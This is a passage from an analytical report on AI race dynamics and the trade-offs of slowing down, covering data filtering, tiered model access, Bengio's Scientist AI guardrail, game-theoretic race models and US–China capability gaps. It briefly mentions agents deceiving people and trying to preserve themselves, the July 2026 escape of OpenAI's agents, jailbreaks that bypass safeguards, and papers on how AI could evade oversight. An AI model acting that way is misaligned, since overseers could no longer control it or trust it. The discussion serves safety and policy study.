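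The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of a harmful subject. Models protected by circuit breaking regained their knowledge of the subject after a little fine-tuning. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the protection, but the same training taught the filtered models nothing about the risky subjects.

The attack took little compute in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. The harder part may be finding suitable text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group that led the work, claims only that filtering resists tampering, and expresses the hope that this is enough against people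 who are short of data, which would not include a government weapons programme.

The filter fails more quickly when a user supplies the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

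A filtered model with a search engine can still look up much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine, so the model would add little. That is fair for a weak model, but a frontier model may understand the papers it finds far better than the person who asked for them, and its general ability to read and reason would then help that person.

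### Filtering at Anthropic, and in later experiments

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the researchers describe this as a reduction of a third, measured relative to guessing. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. The researchers left the question of whether fine-tuning could undo the effect for later work.

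Their results also show how hard it is to decide what to delete. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at sorting the team's artificial documents. But when the team added it to the filter for real training data, the resulting model answered the harmful questions slightly better than a model trained on unfiltered data.

Anthropic later came to prefer classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers over filtering training data as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, explained in 2026 that removing only the most specific information had little effect. To make a difference, Anthropic would probably have had to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to work less well as models did more of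 their own research with tools.

Wei gave no figures. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, speaking for himself, replied that outsiders needed to know how carefully Anthropic had filtered and whether it had replaced the deleted text with harmless biology. In his experiments, that replacement had prevented most of the damage to useful knowledge. Anthropic sells its models to life scientists, so it has a commercial reason to consider the drawbacks of broad filtering too great, but it has also tried filtering on models closer to the ones people use.

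It matters a great deal to a frontier lab whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters to be ignorant of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page on farming with one sentence about a disease would lose only that sentence. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was only about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little of their knowledge of biology. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

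This is encouraging, but the largest model was about a quarter the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, which were also far from the frontier. Medicine is also a broad subject with its own vocabulary, and a filter can recognise it more easily than the few steps that separate vaccine research from weapons research.

Developers can supplement data filtering by also training a model against the unwanted subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data and, in the same run, trained their model to predict such text less well. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as with filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one.

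The results for specialised biology models are less comforting. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may be able to recover the harmful abilities by fine-tuning the model. Even without fine-tuning, researchers could use the model's internal representations to predict a virus's virulence about as well as with a model trained on unfiltered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restores. Still, a model trained on filtered data can apparently gain some of the abilities the filter was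 meant to prevent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs exact facts to help with a virus, and only a small part of its training text contains them, but it needs no special knowledge to be abusive or try to comply with a harmful request. Hacking is a difficult case because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists whether filtering can separate defensive from offensive skills as an open question.

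### One model, several levels of access

In practice, the leading labs have relied more on controlling who may use an ability. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. It did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but extra safeguards stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved work in those fields, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain American organisations can get it. OpenAI similarly makes some of GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities public and restricts others.

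This slows a lab very little. Its researchers keep the full model, ordinary customers still pay for most of what it can do, and approved customers can pay for the rest. People with good reasons but no approval lose out, such as a virology student who gets an answer from an older model. Fable 5 also passes some requests that look like distillation attempts to an older model. That makes Fable 5 harder for rivals to copy, so at least one of the safeguards protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public.

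But restricting access to an ability limits only its use. The model still has the ability, and anyone who stole the weights would get it too. Users can sometimes get around the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. Rathi and Radford note that jailbreaks can take few resources to find, even where a company screens every request. Customer tiers also don't prevent accidents inside the lab, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

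A lab could combine restricted access with filtering the training data, so that the public version lacks the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model plus a database of the missing facts, which would make the model's ability to use supplied text an advantage. The lab could also train the filtered model further on the deleted text and offer that version only to registered specialists. But a lab that wants a different set of abilities for each group of customers has to train and run a model for each, which is expensive.

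Two methods aim to get the same result from a single model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training a model to store its knowledge of a subject in a dedicated group of parameters, which the developer can remove afterwards. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the network trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the main network does so only part of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can switch off for ordinary users.

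Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models of up to five billion parameters. Switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the method required one training run instead of five. As with filtering, it removed more of the targeted ability in larger models, while the loss of other abilities stayed small. But they tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so a determined attacker might recover much more of what was removed.

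Their measure of how much ability is lost to safety is useful for the dispute about pace. They ask how much ordinary training would have produced an equally good model. In a small experiment on children's stories, the figure for general ability was 94% with modules and 96% with separate filtered models. If a frontier lab lost the same share of a 100-day training run, it would lose the equivalent of about six days with modules or four with filtering, far less than the six weeks by which Anthropic postponed its next run. With as many as 20 removable subjects, the figure was around 88%, or a loss of 12 days. These numbers shouldn't be expected to hold for a frontier system, but a lab could measure and publish its own.

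### Systems that answer but do not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues that the greatest danger comes from agents, systems that plan and act on their own in pursuit of goals. Experiments have already shown agents deceiving people and trying to preserve themselves. The paper proposes removing agency rather than knowledge, by building a Scientist AI that would explain the world without trying to change it.

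One part of the design develops theories that could explain the available data and tracks how likely each one is. The other answers questions by working out what those theories imply, and gives a probability instead of a confident assertion when they imply different answers. Neither part has a goal beyond accuracy. Researchers could use the system to suggest explanations and experiments, including in AI safety.

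Scientist AI could also supervise agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. The agent might be dishonest about its intentions, but Scientist AI would have no incentive to help it.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit organisation, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The 2025 proposal is a plan for a system and contains no measurement of how much ability a lab would give up by following it. A user can turn a system that answers questions into an agent by asking what to do next, carrying out the answer and asking again. To prevent this, a developer would have to control how people connect the system to other software, much as labs now control who may use their models.

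For a commercial lab, the main objection is that customers pay for agents. The leading companies are building systems that can do a worker's tasks, and a lab that sold only answers would lose revenue to them. It would then lose staff, computing power and influence over what others build, if the argument for staying at the frontier is right.

Bengio's proposal partly addresses the problem of keeping pace. If Scientist AI works as a guardrail, companies can keep selling agents and add it as a check on them. Its developer then needs other companies to adopt it but does not have to outsell them. Bengio also chose to develop it at a nonprofit, where donors can fund work that customers would not pay for.

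A guardrail has to understand what it is checking. If agents become much more capable than the system that supervises them, its estimates of harm will be least reliable when people need them most. Scientist AI's understanding would therefore have to keep up with the frontier, which may take more computing power than donors will pay for. It might be cheapest for a frontier lab to build the guardrail itself, but the guardrail's safety would then depend on a company that profits from the agents.

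### The abilities a lab cannot filter out

Selective limits work best against someone with modest skill and resources who wants help with a narrow subject, such as making a pathogen more dangerous. Few customers need that knowledge, so a lab can filter it out or restrict it and remain competitive. These limits protect the public less if another developer offers an unfiltered model of similar strength.

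General research ability is harder to limit. A model speeds up AI research by writing code, designing experiments and reasoning about the results. Removing the training text that teaches these skills would make the model less useful to programmers and scientists, who are among its best customers. Restricting customers' access does not help either, because the lab's own researchers keep the full model. Scientist AI might even speed up AI research, since it is meant to accelerate science, and its answers to good questions about machine learning would help people build stronger systems even if it never took actions itself.

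Narrower filtering of training data might help prevent loss of control. Chen and colleagues suggest deleting research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or sabotage their work, along with text that encourages such behavior. Wei also left open the possibility of removing papers on how developers monitor their models. A model without this knowledge might find it harder to evade oversight. But a capable enough model could work out some of it, and a model that does AI research for its developers will probably need to read such papers.

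Selective limits on dangerous abilities slow a lab down only a little, largely because they don't restrict the general abilities that keep it at the frontier. To slow the growth of AI capability, a lab still has to limit its own researchers or build weaker models, and both make it harder to keep pace.

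## What race models and experiments predict

A lab that slows down alone takes a risk, because the outcome depends on how its rivals react. In Grace's payoff tables, each player either builds or holds back. In other models, labs choose how fast to go, and the models predict the outcome if each lab pursues its own interests. Nobody can test these models on a real race to superhuman AI, so their numbers are illustrations. The models are still useful for finding which assumptions make slowing down alone look wise or foolish.

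### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build the first AI, which is so powerful that only the winner matters. Each team can go faster by skipping safety measures. The model uses these symbols:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill and resources can make a big difference.
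- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- c − s is the team's speed. The fastest team wins.
- 1 − s is the chance of disaster, where s is the winner's level of safety.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

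Suppose the teams know one another's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s, since the leader avoids disaster with probability s. The second team gains by overtaking only if

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s > Δ / e

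The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ / e and still win, or to 1 if its lead is larger than e. With a smaller lead, if it went above Δ / e, the second team would cut its own safety and overtake. This is an equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Teams further back don't affect the result, because they would have to give up even more safety to win.

The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ / e:

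| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |

A leader with a small lead takes almost no precautions, although it fears a disaster as much as anyone. With a large lead it takes many, and twice as many if the teams care half as much about losing.

### More teams, and more knowledge

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in most versions of the model, because the top two teams in a larger field tend to be closer together, with an average gap of μ / (n + 1).

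Knowledge of capabilities matters too. If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses s = μ / (n × e). If each team knows only its own, it chooses s = c / (1 + (n − 1) × e). Safety cannot exceed 1 in either case. With μ = 1, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
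|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that, in their race model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team knows it is a close second, it can see that a small cut in safety would win the race, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. Whether it is safer for teams to know every team's capability or only their own depends on enmity, which is how much each team minds another team winning.

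More teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary a lot. The winner among many teams is likely to be very capable, so it can take more precautions without losing its lead. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the average risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The model can also describe a leader that takes more precautions than its lead allows. With a lead of 0.05 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the second team's is 0.05. If the leader raises its safety to 0.6 and the second team doesn't notice, the second team wins with a safety of 0.05, and the risk rises from 90% to 95%. But if the second team sees the change, it can raise its own safety to almost 0.55 and still win. If it does, the risk falls to about 45%, even though the leader has lost the race.

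This favorable result depends on the rival fearing a disaster as much as the careful lab does. The model assumes this, since a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival that thought the danger was imaginary would have no reason to add precautions just because it was able to.

Reducing enmity can also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies firms that promise to share any extreme profits from AI, so that each loses less if a rival wins. When no firm is clearly ahead, the right promise can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every firm better off. The gains are largest in the most dangerous races.

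### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each team in the 2016 model chooses once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms react to each other over time. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, more slowly than a racing firm's capability.

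A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then strike at any time, and the risk can grow as that firm's capability rises further. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. The firms care only about profit.

Firms pace by moving along the threshold at speed g. If they race together instead, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm whose rival will race regardless gains more from racing, (1 − g)α, because slowing down would reduce its own growth without slowing its rival. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with λ, a single number that summarises the danger from racing.

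| Danger from racing (λ) | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | The firms race, and permanent pacing cannot last |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is possible, but racing at all times is not |

In the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, λ is 0.9 and the leader is on the threshold with a small lead. The leader slows to the speed of the threshold while its rival races to catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both firms are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its expected profit is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start.

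The same slowdown can succeed or fail, depending on what the rival does after catching up. Even when it succeeds, the leader gives up its whole lead, because the follower races until it catches up. When the danger is above the upper limit, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

In this model, a leader whose capability is already far above the threshold never slows down, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and the danger would continue in the meantime. That is a reason for labs to start pacing early, whereas Grace thought a lab with a limited lead might do better to save its restraint for later.

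Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their progress until they release a model. A firm that secretly races for L months, while its rival keeps to speed g, builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival can respond. If g is one half and the firm races secretly for four months, its lead equals two months of racing. At moderate levels of danger, the firms can keep pacing only if the delay before a model becomes public is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore expect embedded evaluators to make pacing easier.

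Knowledge of rivals makes things worse in *Racing to the Precipice* because a team can use it only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In the newer model, firms can also use it to punish a cheat by racing, and fear of that punishment deters them from cheating.

In this model, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. The model therefore leaves out the safety work a lab might do by moving engineers to alignment during a pause, and the work it could do only at the frontier, by studying a stronger AI system than its rivals have.

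### Splitting an industry among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models what happens when more firms share the same total resources. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. Having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI is more likely to end in doom if anyone achieves it.

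They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI and above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of this number and lowers it on the other.

The effect of one lab slowing down alone depends on where its resources go. If it moves its own people and chips from speed to safety, it reverses a little of the shift toward speed that competition caused, as long as its rivals don't speed up in response. If it closes and its rivals absorb everything it had, the industry has fewer firms, which is safer in the model. This weakens a careful lab's argument that it joined the race to make it safer, although in the same analysis the entry of a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances.

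### Why labs race, and by how much

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates a lab's motives for speed and quantifies each. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses top human experts in every field. Three labs each put a fixed 5% of their computing power into safety research, choose what share to put into capability research, and use the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

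Slowing down reduces danger in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time, so each new level of capability arrives when people know more. But a lab also dislikes waiting for its profits, and an earlier arrival improves its chance of a commercial prize. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. Gan calls the required amount the hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

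Here the number of labs, N, is three, and the discount rate, r, is 0.25% a month. The prize is a share of the industry's final value, and that share, π, is set at half. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of the prize. It is set at 0.075, which means a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month. The discount rate is multiplied by three because a lab counts only its own third of the danger its speed creates. If one rule set the pace for every lab, no lab could gain on another, and the hurdle would be just the discount rate of 0.25%.

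| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most a year of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption of the model, not a prediction, and Gan uses the model to examine what could make labs race that fast. Discounting and the neglect of shared danger are not enough to explain that speed by themselves.

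The prize's share of the extra risk from racing depends on which of the two motives Gan removes first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If labs already count all the danger they create, removing the prize closes the remaining 39%. The average across the two orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

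More competitors make restraint harder in this model too. Two labs would devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and face a 53% risk, whereas four or five would devote as much as the model allows and face an 81% risk. Gan also tests a rule that requires every lab to devote 25% to safety research instead of 5%. The labs respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 54%. For the same reason, the audits in the White House Accord would not slow the race in this model.

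One result conflicts with the worry that a leader's releases speed up its rivals. If every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan warns that real releases are late and incomplete, which restores part of the motive to race, and that foreign rivals would read them too.

Gan also calculates what happens if one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06% and the other two choose freely. The other two slow down from 50% to 35%, and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-percentage-point reduction is only 27% of the reduction from a common rule, but it is a lot for one company to achieve.

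Most of the reduction comes from the restrained lab itself, because each lab contributes a third of the danger. Even if its rivals had not reacted, the risk would have fallen to about 61%. The frontier hardly slows, since by Gan's formulas the rivals finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The restrained lab's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%, so a company is unlikely to hold back voluntarily.

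When one lab holds back, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with what a lab keeps without winning, because a rival that is now more likely to win has more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize is smaller, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by speeding up.

### Falling behind in an online experiment

These models assume that labs make calculated decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a technological race, with each participant playing a company against one other person. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished.

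In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. The choices also earned points:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 points | 2 points |

The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

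From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would choose it less often at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference that only just reached statistical significance.

Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a bet with widely different outcomes. This choice did not predict how often they played Unsafe, although the researchers had also expected attitudes to risk to matter.

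The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions and found that the rival's last move best predicted a player's choice. In their simpler analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In their most detailed analysis, the odds were 1.8 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

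The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe.

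The researchers did not predict any of these patterns in their preregistration. The effect of the rival's last move also shrank, and narrowly missed significance, in a preregistered analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall. That adjustment matters because two players who copy each other are hard to tell apart from two who both like to play Unsafe.

To interpret the results, the researchers simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. With a maximum risk of 10%, players who always chose Unsafe did best. At 60%, players did well by starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival's last move. At 90%, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival.

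### From a game to a company

The rules of the game explain some of the Unsafe play. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, with a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. A sensible person might well choose Unsafe once without fear of falling behind, and might do so as readily when the maximum risk is 60% as when it is 90%.

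Real labs differ from the players in more important ways. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the winner, so a rival's recklessness was not itself a danger to the other players. In the arguments about catastrophe, one lab's mistake harms everyone, including labs that have fallen behind. The players were also anonymous, could not talk to each other, and could earn a bonus of at most £5. A lab has investors, lawyers, a reputation and employees with consciences, and it may see only part of what its rivals are doing.

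Every participant in the game also had one rival and the same prize for winning, so the experiment cannot show how much more recklessly people behave because they are in a race. An experiment in which some people developed the technology alone would give better evidence of this.

The players' tendency to answer a rival's last move in kind might carry over to AI labs. People often do this in other repeated games, so company executives may do it too. If they do, a lab's rivals will be a little more likely to play safe when they see it play safe, and to cut corners when they see it cut corners. But the players saw each other's choices after every round, so a lab cannot expect the same response if it slows down in secret or if its rivals don't believe it has slowed down.

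### When slowing alone lowers the total risk

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down sharply always lowers the total risk, at least with the main set of numbers. Even if its two rivals raced as fast as the model allows in response, the risk would fall from 75% to about 68%. The lab removes its own third of the danger, and the rivals cannot add that much by speeding up.

But the labs in Gan's model are all equally dangerous, and people who want careful labs at the frontier believe that some real labs are safer than others. Suppose the careful lab contributes only a tenth of the danger instead of a third. When it slows down, the total risk rises to about 78% if its rivals race flat out, but falls to about 71% if they keep their old pace. The more careful a lab already is, the less it can reduce the risk by slowing down, and the more easily its rivals can cancel that benefit by speeding up.

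*Racing to the Precipice* is less favourable to restraint because, in its model, only the winner can cause a disaster. A careful lab that gives up the lead therefore doesn't remove the danger, since another lab will win instead. Holding back lowers the risk if the lab's lead is long enough to allow time for the extra safety work, or if the rival that overtakes it sees that it has more time and uses it to be more careful. It raises the risk if the rival wins without adding any precautions. Which model fits better depends on whether the danger comes mostly from the first system to reach some level of capability or from every strong system that anyone builds. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that a lab doesn't need to win the race to cause harm.

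In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's slowdown can lead to lasting safety if its rival, after catching up, would rather pace than race. If the rival keeps racing, the slowdown only postpones the danger. The rival is more likely to pace if it believes that AI threatens its own profits and if it can see what the other lab is building.

Finally, slowing down helps only if the extra time makes AI safer. If safety knowledge did not grow in Gan's model, slowing down would raise the risk, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer. This would be true even if every lab slowed down together.

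## How large the leads are, and how much followers depend on the leader

A lab considering a delay needs two numbers from the opening illustration: its lead over the next developer (L) and the share of its delay that it passes on to rivals who follow it (f). Race models use assumed values for both. Researchers have estimated leads many times, mostly between the United States and China, and have recently begun to estimate how much followers depend on leaders.

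### How far apart the models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, so a difference in points can be roughly converted into months.

The leading American labs are close together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out three weeks later and scored 152.0 in another Epoch table. Two points equal about a month and a half of progress, but each score's uncertainty is larger than that gap, so OpenAI may have been ahead. This fits Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

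Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a little more. The best open-weight model in the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was probably also the best Chinese model, so this gap overlaps with the one between the two countries.

There are several estimates for Chinese models. NDTV reports one from the UK's AI Security Institute, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes a joint assessment by the American and British governments. The Next Web (2026) covers Stanford's annual AI Index, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

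| Comparison | Gap | Measure and date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 2 points, or about 1.5 months | Epoch's index, late 2025 | Smaller than the uncertainty in the scores |
| Closed and open-weight models | 4 months on average | Epoch's index, since January 2026 | Uses public release dates |
| Closed and Chinese open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Uses public release dates |
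| American and Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch's index, since 2023 | Uses public release dates |
| American models and Kimi K3 | About 6 months | Joint government assessment of cyber abilities, 2026 | Covers one model and one field |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's best model | 2.7% | Users' votes on the Arena website, March 2026 | Measures preference and can't easily be converted into months |
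| Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65 points against 47 | Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | The firm had just changed its method |

Stanford's 2.7% is a poor measure of the American lead because Arena scores work like chess ratings, where the difference in points matters and the ratio doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's model scored 1,464. A 39-point difference means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Someone who asks for help with an email may not notice a difference that matters a great deal in AI research.

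### What public releases hide

Most of these estimates compare the dates on which companies released their models. While Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, its position looked weaker from outside than it was. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, whereas Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Its writer personally estimates that this adds about two months to the American lead.

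Published estimates also tend to measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. A lab deciding how long it can wait needs the second number, which is a forecast.

The time by which a follower has trailed in the past can differ a lot from the time it would need to catch up. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases but expects that to become a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such access. Moonshot could therefore need much longer than six months to close what was previously a six-month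 gap.

### How followers catch up

Distillation is the best-documented way to follow a leader. Frontier labs now get many of their improvements from reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms spend more than half of their computing power on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Distillation lets a follower skip much of this work by training on the stronger model's finished answers. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the follower can also choose prompts that target a particular skill.

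Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation by Chinese firms. Anthropic gave the most detailed report, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five firms over five months. Most came from Alibaba, whose campaign concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's improvement and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

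The number of messages is a poor measure of how much they helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the campaigns Anthropic first described had very mixed effects, and adds that most distillation is fairly benign work such as cleaning up existing data. The follower also needs its own chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading American labs, explains that the result depends partly on how much computing power the follower has for training.

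Followers learn from the leader in other ways. ChinaTalk calls them all "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides behind another to avoid the wind.

One way for followers to catch up is to use methods that the leader has already shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one, o1, even though they had little public information about how it worked.

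Followers also pay less for training material. Frontier labs buy the newest specialised datasets and reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks), and suppliers often sell the same material to other labs months later for far less. In ChinaTalk's example, a lab that waits can pay a tenth of the price and spend the savings elsewhere.

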